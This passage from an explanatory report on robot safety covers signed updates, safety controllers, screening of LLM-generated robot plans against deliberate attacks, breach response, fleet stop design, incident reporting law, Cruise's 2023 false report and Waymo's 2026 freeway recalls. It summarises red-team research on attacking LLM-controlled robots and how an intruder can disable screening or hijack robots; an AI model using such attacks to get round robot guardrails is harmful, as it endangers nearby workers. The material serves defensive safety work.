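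Signed updates protect the robot's software. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the update, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the update makes the check fail. Encryption alone is a weaker protection if attackers can get the key. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this problem in Unitree's updates in February 2026. An outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it, though there was no publicly documented way to install one without the owner's knowledge. Signatures also don't protect the robot if someone steals the signing key or if the manufacturer signs an update that contains a mistake.

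If each robot has its own key, stealing one doesn't unlock the rest. Unique credentials would have made the 2025 Unitree attack much harder to spread. Each Shark vacuum did have its own certificate, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. In Laflamme's case, the cloud service gave a robot's key to people who didn't own the robot. The warehouse therefore needs to check whether each credential is unique, what it permits, and who can obtain it.

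A safety controller that the network can't reach is the best protection against injury, because it can still enforce limits after an intruder has taken over the main computer. If the controller caps speed at 0.5 m/s near people, no message from the cloud can raise the cap. Changing its settings should require a technician to be at the robot with a physical key.

The controller protects people only from the hazards it checks for. An intruder could make a two-legged robot lean until it falls without exceeding any speed or force limit. False sensor readings could prevent the controller from detecting a person, and someone could misuse the technician's access. The managers should therefore check whether the manufacturer assumed that the main computer would work as intended when it tested the controller.

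### Screening instructions and plans

Some robots use a large language model to turn an instruction into a written plan before they move. A screen can check the plan first. RoboGuard, one such system, gives a separate language model a set of safety rules and a description of the scene. The model turns them into formal logic. For the example warehouse, one rule might be

G(hatch 4 open → ¬ robot in aisle 4)

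G means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The rule forbids a robot from being in aisle 4 while that aisle's hatch is open. A conventional program then checks whether any step of the plan would break a rule.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested RoboGuard against deliberate attacks in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. They found that RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

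That is a strong result, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of 28 attempts succeeded. The warehouse could limit this risk by alerting a supervisor after a few refusals. It should also use its own instructions to measure how many useful tasks are lost. A 0.1% loss would be too small to notice in an experiment but would mean 32 refused boxes a day.

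Some malicious instructions are physically safe. For example, a thief might ask a robot to carry a box to the loading door. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether an action is authorised. In a small live test, it rejected every unauthorised action that language models produced, but it has not yet been tested at full scale.

Systems also differ in how they handle an unsafe plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which rejects unsafe tasks and asks the user to define any hazard missing from its library. Asking the user works only if the user is not the attacker. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes other systems that look for the closest safe version of the plan. Repairing a plan lets work continue after an innocent mistake, but the system should still record the original request, or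 staff may never learn of an attempted attack.

*PROTEA* (2026) introduced HarmPlan, a collection of harmless and malicious plans that developers can use to compare methods of screening plans. It covers six kinds of harm at three levels of difficulty. Screening is less useful for a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, because there may be no written plan to check. Such a robot depends more on limits on movement, such as control barrier functions. An intruder who controls the computer that screens the plans can also turn the screening off.

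### Responding to an attack

The warehouse needs to prepare its response in advance, since an infection could spread faster than managers can hold a meeting.

| Step | In the example warehouse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare the robots' reports with network logs and aisle cameras | A hijacked robot reports that all is well |
| Isolate | Clear people from the aisles, block network traffic and disable Bluetooth | Infected robots still reach others by radio |
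| Move to a safe state | Have the robots kneel, or trigger a stop through the safety controller | A hijacked robot ignores the command to kneel |
| Revoke access | Cancel passwords, keys and remote sessions from a clean computer | The intruder keeps a forgotten account |
| Patch | Install the correction on one robot, test it, then update the rest | Altered software blocks the update |
| Verify | Check the installed software with a tool outside the robot | The robot displays a false version number |
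| Tell users and authorities | Inform staff and the manufacturer, then confirm when it is safe to return | News arrives after other sites have been attacked |

The order of these steps is flexible. If a robot is moving towards someone, staff should stop it before working on the network. Isolation may also stop the whole fleet, because the robots stop when they lose their regular signal. Staff must start telling people early, although the last messages go out only when the work is complete.

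Verification is the easiest step to skip. Makris warned that an intruder could secretly disable a robot's ability to install new software. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that someone with physical access to a Unitree Go2 could alter its software so deeply that the owner could no longer verify it. If the warehouse can't check a robot independently, the manufacturer may have to reinstall everything or replace the computer. Staff should copy the logs first, because reinstalling can erase the evidence.

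The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set reporting deadlines for manufacturers of connected products since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
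| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A manufacturer must send its warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, even on a weekend. It must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. These duties cover products already on the market, but most road vehicles fall under separate rules. The Act's other main requirements, including those on security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

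The deadlines might not have helped Unitree's customers in 2025. They start when the manufacturer learns that someone is maliciously exploiting a flaw, not when a researcher reports one, and AHA! listed only a proof of concept. The warehouse does not have to report under these rules unless it counts as the manufacturer, so its contract should say whom to call and how quickly. If an intruder obtained camera images of workers, EU data protection law may require the warehouse to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and separate rules cover reporting injuries.

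### The remote shutdown dilemma

A command that stops every robot at once would be very useful against an infection that could spread through the warehouse in seven minutes, but also to anyone who stole it. With the 1% chance of a fall per stop assumed earlier, stopping 100 robots would cause one fall on average. A thief could also time the stop to do the most harm, such as during a fire alarm, when stationary robots would block the way out.

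Some robots have poorly protected stop commands. Anyone within radio range could power down some versions of the older Unitree Go1 without logging in, according to cvelogic's *unitree CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (10)*. An intruder could steer the Vision 60 robot and trigger its emergency stop, and INCIBE listed no fix.

Leaving out the fleet stop command is not clearly safer, because staff would then have to approach hijacked robots one at a time to press their stop buttons. But if the command goes to a robot's main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can block it. A dependable fleet stop has to reach the safety controller, but that controller should not be reachable over the network.

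One compromise is to wire the safety controller to a separate radio receiver that can pass on only one message, "stop". The receiver can't start a robot, change a limit or install software, so someone who steals the command can interrupt work but can't steer a robot. Someone could still jam the radio, which would stop every robot designed to stop when it loses the signal. Robots therefore have to respond to the "stop" message with the gentlest stop available, ideally kneeling clear of exits, instead of cutting power.

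Anyone in the warehouse should be able to stop a nearby robot, because a person in danger has no time to enter a password. A stop for the whole building could come from a wired button in a supervised room. The manufacturer's ability to stop every customer's robots is much more dangerous, since one stolen account could halt thousands of machines in hospitals, shops and factories. The manufacturer could require two people to approve that command and send it to one site at a time where possible. These safeguards would delay the response to a real attack by minutes, which is probably worth accepting if each site can stop its own fleet immediately.

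## Securing, reporting and investigating an incident

After a robot hurts someone, what staff do in the next few hours can affect how severe the injury becomes and whether the evidence survives. This is true whether an intruder took control of the robot or it slipped.

### The first hours

If one of the example robots has fallen across a worker's legs, the most urgent danger is that it will move, because a robot that tries to stand up may push against the worker instead of the floor. A colleague should therefore trigger the emergency stop before doing anything else. Cutting the power should do little further harm because the robot has already fallen. If it were still upright and leaning on the worker, cutting the power could bring all 60 kg down on them, so colleagues would need to support it first.

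Someone should call an ambulance and ask whether to lift the robot or wait. Three or four people can lift a 60 kg robot straight up, but dragging it could worsen a fracture. Remote staff should not move the robot, even if they have a good camera view, unless someone beside the worker asks them to.

Once the worker is free, staff lock out the robot's power. They also close the aisle, or the other 99 robots may keep walking past people kneeling on the floor.

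The next step is to preserve the evidence. Staff photograph the robot, the floor and the box before cleaning up, and write down what each witness saw, including any remote worker who was connected. Nobody should restart the robot or let it install an update, since either could erase data. Many recorders also delete their oldest data when they run out of space. A robot with four cameras, each producing 5 megabits per second, records 9 gigabytes an hour and fills a 256-gigabyte drive in about 28 hours. If it went back to work after a near miss, the video of the event could be gone within two working days. Video from other robots that recorded the event can be lost in the same way.

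The managers also have to decide quickly whether to pause similar robots. If a joint has visibly snapped, it may be enough to inspect that joint on the others. If nobody knows the cause, or the shared policy may be at fault, they should pause the whole fleet. A four-hour pause would delay 8,000 boxes, which seems minor compared with a second injury.

Staff should handle a near miss the same way as an injury, except for the medical response. With 1.6 falls a day, they can't close an aisle and interview witnesses for each one. The robots could save their data automatically after every fall, and staff could follow the full procedure only when a worker was within reach, about once every two months.

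### Reporting deadlines

The last step is to notify the authorities. The table gives the main duties for accidents in December 2026. Hijackings have separate deadlines.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | A worker's death | 8 hours | Employer |
| US workplaces | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours of the incident | 24 hours | Employer |
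| US automated driving | A crash with a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a blow to someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 calendar days | Companies the regulator has named |
| US automated driving | Less serious crashes with property damage, with some exceptions | 15th of the following month | Same |
| US consumer products | Information suggesting a dangerous defect, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or a breach of safety rules | 24 hours | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer |
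| EU AI Act (not yet in effect for robots) | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider of the AI system |

The workplace deadlines come from *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The law firm Ogletree explains that they run from when the employer knows, or reasonably should know, of the outcome. OSHA's *A summary of the Fatality and Severe Injury and Illness Reporting Requirements* defines hospitalisation as formal admission for care or treatment. An employer therefore doesn't have to report a warehouse worker's broken ankle if the worker goes home from the emergency room the same evening.

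The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects the crash reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that a company must report a crash even if it has only heard an allegation from a journalist or customer. The requirement applies only if the automated system was driving during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

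For home robots, CPSC, the consumer product regulator, encourages companies to report while they are still investigating, and its staff advise, "when in doubt, report." Perhaps none of these American duties would apply if a shelf-stocking robot injured a supermarket customer.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the AI Act's reporting rule, sets the EU deadlines. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before changing the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, such as by retraining a suspect policy. The 15 days can run from when the deployer learns of the incident, so the warehouse has good reason to call the manufacturer straight away.

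The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start later. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of Commission slides on the draft amendment, explains that such duties have no practical effect until those rules apply. The Article 73 duties therefore start with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for sensitive uses and by August 2028 for AI in products, including machinery. An older announcement, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still gives August 2026 as the start date.

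Home robots that stay under the AI Act have a further exemption. If a company sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear how many policy updates a robot can receive before its design counts as significantly changed.

### How a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian

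The best-documented failure to report an incident properly followed a crash in San Francisco at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked, ran over the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 m), according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

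The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated the company's response, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car. According to *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car's detection system also failed to detect the person underneath.

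According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and could have dragged the woman up to 100 feet, five times as far as it did. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software mistook this for a faulty wheel sensor.

Pulling over after a collision is dangerous when the software may be wrong about what the car has hit. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and it moved before remote staff had connected, so they could not have stopped it. A rule to stay put after any collision that might involve a person, until someone has checked, would have prevented this, though the car would have blocked a lane.

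### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Luu's notes give this timeline for the night and the following day.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press release that blames the Nissan |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging is ready, but staff receive no notification for over four hours |
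| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on, probably with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 staff attend a meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise plays the video for NHTSA, but it freezes or goes black at key moments |
| 11:30 a.m. | The same thing happens with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineering and safety teams ask about grounding the fleet, and two top executives refuse |
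| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise uploads the full video to NHTSA |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA a written report that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport officials, police and firefighters see the full video and ask about the dragging |

Cruise had planned to rely on the video to inform regulators in its briefings. When the video froze, employees did not mention the part that regulators had missed, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise emphasised Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in those briefings.

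The written report's omission of the dragging is harder to excuse, because NHTSA's form specifically asked for post-crash details and the company's leaders had known about the dragging since the morning. The follow-up report, which a paralegal filed on 11 October, also left it out because nobody had told the paralegal to add it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. NHTSA had received the full video an hour before the false report, so the omission could hardly have hidden the dragging from the agency for long.

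The DMV did not receive the full video until 13 October, three days after requesting more complete footage. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company soon halted all its operations.

Cruise later received three penalties, all for what it told regulators or failed to tell them, rather than for how its car drove. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and three years of obligations, including annual reports to prosecutors. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

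In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The accident was therefore not the only reason the service ended, although a year of lost business probably contributed.

If Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning, the DMV could have judged the danger to other pedestrians ten days earlier, though the woman's injuries would have been no less severe and the software would still have needed correcting. Cruise would have had much less to hide if the car had stayed where it stopped, but the company would still have had the same poor habits when dealing with regulators.

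### What a recorder has to keep

For the first hours, Cruise's staff relied on a video clip that ended too early. To be useful, a recorder has to capture more than video and keep running after the first impact until someone at the scene stops it.

| Data | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Camera, joint and force readings | Whether the robot could have detected the person |
| Versions and settings of all software | Which other robots might have the same fault |
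| Instructions, planned actions and motor commands | Whether the policy chose the movement or a motor failed to carry it out |
| Stop signals, with the times of sending and arrival | Whether a stop failed, came late or never reached the robot |
| Human inputs, such as remote guidance and resets | Who was in control |

These records need a shared clock. If the robot's clock and the remote worker's differ by half a second, a robot walking at 1 m/s appears 50 cm from its actual position, and a command can appear to come after the movement it caused. The recorder should also be separate from the main computer, because an intruder who controls that computer could rewrite its logs.

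With the camera pictures and the software version, engineers can feed the same inputs to the same policy and check whether it chooses the same movement. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so the recorder needs to save the random numbers too. Otherwise, engineers have to repeat the test many times. They can then change one thing, such as the colour of the worker's jacket, to find out whether it mattered. This works well for a single decision but less well for a whole fall, because a different first step would have changed what the sensors measured afterwards.

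In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It records sensor readings, movements and the robot's control decisions, but makes no moral judgements. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for its use in social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and care centres. The British project RoboTIPS planned to try the device in staged accidents, with volunteers playing witnesses and investigators. Such trials can show whether people who didn't see an event can reconstruct it from the recording, but not how a company would behave if it faced a lawsuit.

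### Looking past the first cause

Investigators usually start with a timeline and then look for the event that set off the accident. In San Francisco, that event was the Nissan hitting the woman, and police concluded that the Nissan's driver was most at fault. Cruise's leaders concentrated on proving this to the media. Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel criticised their "myopic focus" on the company's reputation. The first collision explains why the woman was in front of the taxi, but not why the taxi drove on with her underneath.

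A better method is to ask, for each event in the timeline, what should have interrupted the chain and why it didn't. Suppose a warehouse robot steps on loose packing film and falls on a worker. The film is the first cause, and the obvious remedy is to sweep it up. Investigators should also ask about the design, such as why the robot walks at full speed over a floor it can't grip. When they ask about supervision, they might learn that robots had slipped on film 30 times that month and nobody had read the log. Incentives might explain why, for instance if supervisors earn a bonus for boxes moved and lose half an hour for every slip they record.

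Asking the same questions helps explain Cruise's false reports better than the paralegal's mistake does. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". The chief executive insisted on approving every public statement. Luu argues that much of the behaviour the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than the behaviour at most large ones. If so, replacing a few managers would not have been enough, and other robot companies with similar habits could make the same mistake.

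Investigators also need independence and early access to witnesses. Cruise and General Motors commissioned an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Only after a round of layoffs did the firm learn that two remote workers had described the crash in an earlier internal review, where one reported seeing and hearing the bump. One of the two declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe is a better model, because the agency neither built the car nor licensed it.

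Engineers should test every proposed cause. If they suspect that film caused the fall, they should check whether robots slip on similar film in a closed aisle with a mannequin nearby. They should also count how often robots crossed film without falling, because if they examine only accidents, they can mistake a common condition for a cause.

### Whether companies should share near misses

A single warehouse may see a rare fault only once. If 20 sites shared their near-miss reports, they might recognise it within weeks. Aviation has shared such reports since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, the US space agency. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names from the reports.

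In 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, rejected requests to collect reports of near misses involving driverless cars because they would add to the reporting burden. It estimates that each crash report takes two hours. At that rate, reporting all 584 falls a year in the example warehouse would take about 1,170 hours, more than half of a full-time job. A threshold that required reports only for the six or so falls within reach of a worker would cut this to about 12 hours.

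NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage with the crash reports, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from them. The law firm Crowell (2026) reports that the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have agreed to more evaluation and transparency. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory incident reporting remains essential.

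Companies reasonably fear that a near-miss report will become evidence against them. A report of 30 earlier slips, for example, could help an injured worker prove that the manufacturer knew about the fault. One answer is to bar courts from using the report but leave the robot's logs available to the injured person. This protection should not cover actual injuries or deliberate omissions, or a company in Cruise's position could benefit from it.

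Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding incident details. The law firm Buchalter explains in *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) that the 2023 version of NHTSA's order let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA says the current order takes a consistent approach. A version number reveals little about how software works, but without it outsiders can't tell whether a fault returned after an update. Cruise left the dragging out of its written account, and witnesses and journalists can't point out such omissions in accounts they can't read.

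Privacy is a more serious concern, because a warehouse robot's recorder films workers all day and a home robot may record private conversations. The warehouse can delete ordinary recordings after a few weeks, keep those from incidents longer, and blur faces before sharing any of them. It should also promise not to use the recordings to check how fast people work, because workers who suspect that it does have a good reason to cover a camera or keep quiet about a near miss.

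## Restricting, recalling and returning a fleet to service

If investigators trace a fall in the example warehouse to the learned policy, the other 99 robots have the same fault, even if they have not fallen. The managers have to decide what those robots may do while engineers prepare a correction, and later how much evidence to require before lifting the restrictions.

### A fault in every robot

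In June 2026, Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,871 cars because the cars could drive into freeway construction zones. On a recall form, the manufacturer gives the share of recalled products that have the defect. That share may be low in a mechanical recall, where perhaps only one batch of bolts is weak. Waymo reported 100% in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

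That recall followed 13 incidents in April and May in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones. Twelve of them happened on just two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such clusters are likely when every car runs the same software.

Identical software also lets a company correct a whole fleet quickly, though a faulty update would spread just as fast. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June. A restriction can take effect sooner. Under new Californian rules, emergency officials can direct a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

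A fault is more likely to cause harm in some robots than in others. A robot that slips on packing film is safe in an aisle where nobody unwraps pallets. The managers need to know which robots run the faulty version and which of those will encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. Waymo scoped its June recall similarly, by checking each car's software and whether the car could drive itself on freeways.

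### Choosing a restriction

A restriction that causes little disruption and is easy to lift needs little evidence, and one serious near miss may be enough to justify it. More disruptive measures need a better reason.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Main cost | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar a place or condition | Minutes to hours | Work in that place or condition | Incidents share a location or condition that the robots or staff can reliably identify |
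| Reduce speed | Minutes to hours | Slower work everywhere | Lower speed would make the harm less likely or less severe |
| Disable a function | Hours | The tasks that need it | Incidents happen during one kind of task |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | Recent improvements, including security fixes | The fault appeared after an update, and the old version worked safely in the same conditions |
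| Withdraw the fleet | Minutes to hours | All the work | Serious harm is possible and no narrower measure would reliably prevent it |

Suppose the warehouse has ten equally busy aisles. Closing one would delay about 3,200 boxes a day, while withdrawing the fleet would delay all 32,000. If every slip has happened in the aisle near the packing station, the managers can close that aisle first. But they would be guessing which aisle to close if robots had slipped in several and nobody knew why.

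A restriction fails if it depends on the ability that is faulty. Telling Waymo's cars to stay out of closed lanes would not have helped, because they were failing to recognise closed lanes. A ban on freeways works because the cars can locate freeways from a map.

Waymo also used maps and weather limits in an earlier recall. NHTSA (2026) reported in May that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to a letter from NHTSA, all the affected cars had received tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, while the final remedy was still under development. Weather limits depend on accurate forecasts, however, and floods in San Francisco still trapped several cars in November.

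Slowing the warehouse robots would make collisions gentler but do little about falls. Returning to an earlier software version would work well for the hypothetical update that made robots carry boxes higher. It wouldn't help with slips if the old version slipped as often, and it could reopen a security hole that the update had closed.

### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving in April, May and November. The table's entries up to June come from the company's filing with NHTSA. The autumn counts come from a later filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that filing on the software update of 6 November.

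| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
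| 8 June | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
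| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The bar becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has restricted freeway driving in other states too |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

Press reports differ on some of the November dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. This may be one of the earlier incidents or the one dated 9 November in the filing. Potter also reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway.

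California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both of the company's permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

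One of the two November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of the month, so keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection. The other concerns police hand signals and followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished correcting that fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. A software recall can therefore formally record a repair that the company has already made.

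### What the June remedy missed

The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and give more weight to avoiding them. Until then, a car might drive between cones because its software prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The update also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo changed its operations too, to identify planned construction in advance and let remote staff help more once a car had entered a zone.

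Several of these measures work only after the car has detected the construction zone, and failure to detect it was part of the original fault. If the car classifies a closed lane as open, it won't slow down for the closure. The improved response to emergency vehicles may not have helped in the highway patrol incident either, unless the car had classified its location as near construction.

The autumn entries may also have involved closures that looked different from those in spring. Waymo attributes the autumn entries to unusual circumstances but hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to compare the two sets. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of its driving system, but the November recalls also cover the sixth. Engineers who correct a fault in one generation need to check the next one separately, even if it has different sensors.

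Little public evidence shows what Waymo knew when it returned its cars to freeways. The filing describes the update but gives no test results, such as how many closures the corrected software had handled. Waymo began the return nine days after the first cars received the update and four days before the last ones did. It may have sent back only updated cars and tested them thoroughly, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

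The published counts include no entries between 25 June and 1 October. The update may have worked until a later change undid it, or the cars may have met fewer difficult closures in summer. A count of the closures they passed correctly would help distinguish these explanations. Waymo has not published one, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

There was even less time to judge whether the correction of 6 November worked. Eight entries in 37 days is one every four or five days. At that rate, an update that had no effect would be followed by a week without entries about one time in five, and more often if entries come in clusters. In this case, three cars drove into closed lanes within three days.

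Another of Waymo's remedies is in doubt. In December 2025, the company recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update meant to correct this had failed, because most of the violations it knew about happened afterwards.

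### An imminent hazard or a strong record

Waymo emphasises that none of its cars' entries into closed lanes caused a collision or injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same about the spring entries. The company called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents" and can cite far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Barring its cars from freeways may make travel less safe if some passengers drive themselves instead and crash more often than Waymo's cars would have.

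California's DMV considers Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. There were 24 entries, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. Even if they were independent, zero collisions in 24 entries would be compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 12% per entry. A car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them. Waymo's overall average can be good despite a danger this rare.

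The incidents are also hard to call isolated, because they continued after operational changes in April, a recall in June and an update in November. The DMV's action was fairly narrow, since it removed the cars only from the roads where the problem occurred. In 2023, by contrast, it suspended Cruise's entire driverless permit.

The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Potter reports no timetable for its review. The agency would make the decision easier to predict and harder to influence if it said how much proof was enough. For example, it could ask Waymo to test the software on 3,000 varied closures, with a specialist behind the wheel, and require that it enter none of them. By the rule of three, passing would put the software's failure rate below one in 1,000 closures.

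### Testing a fix

Engineers first have to reproduce the fault, because a test that the old software passes can't show that the new software is better. In the packing film example, robots fall 5% of the time when they step on film. The engineers lay film in a closed aisle, attach a robot to a loose overhead safety line and have it walk across the film with the old software. About 60 crossings give a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They then repeat the crossing 300 times with the new software. With the old software, the robot would have fallen about 15 times, so if it never falls with the new software, the correction has clearly helped and the fall rate on that film is probably below 1%.

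The next step is to vary the conditions, because a policy may learn to handle the exact film in the test and still slip on another brand. The engineers could try wet film, dust and flattened cardboard, and have the robot turn or carry its heaviest box. For a driverless car, they might try closures at night, missing signs, knocked-over cones and a police car in place of a barrier. Simulation lets engineers change a recorded incident in hundreds of ways, but they should repeat some of the trials on a real road.

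A fix can also introduce new faults. A robot that takes shorter steps to avoid slipping may need longer to stop, so it would need a larger separation distance from workers. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so a false detection could leave a car moving slowly in fast traffic. Engineers should repeat the tests that the old version passed, including those for protective stops, and measure how often the new behaviour appears when it isn't needed.

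The manufacturer can then release the fix to ten robots, as in the original staged release. This will reveal common new problems but will do little to test whether the fix works on film. Robots in this example rarely step on film, so the ten will do so only about five times in 10,000 hours. A fix that did nothing would have almost an 80% chance of getting through that stage without a fall on film. The aisle tests are better evidence of whether the fix works, and the gradual release limits the harm from anything the tests missed.

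The managers should decide in advance what will trigger another pause. Three limits would suit this example:

- one fall on film, which should happen in only about 5% of such stages if the fix has reduced the fall rate on film to 1%
- any fall within reach of a worker
- more than 12 falls of any kind in 10,000 hours

A pause should also restore the previous restriction automatically. Otherwise, the managers would have to argue for closing the aisle again just after telling everyone the problem was solved.

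### Recalling humanoids and home robots

Waymo owns every car in its recalls, so it had no customers to notify and could keep the cars off freeways whenever it chose. Most robot manufacturers, by contrast, sell their machines. It is unclear whether any company has formally recalled a humanoid, or recalled a home robot because of how its learned software behaves.

The power to order a recall depends on the country and on who uses the robot. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall of a home robot, although most companies agree to one without an order. OSHA can penalise an employer who uses a dangerous robot but can't make the manufacturer recall it. A recall of the example warehouse's robots would therefore depend largely on the manufacturer, its contracts and the threat of lawsuits. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can require a manufacturer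 to withdraw or recall unsafe machines, whether a warehouse or a household uses them. China's State Administration for Market Regulation can order recalls of defective consumer goods.

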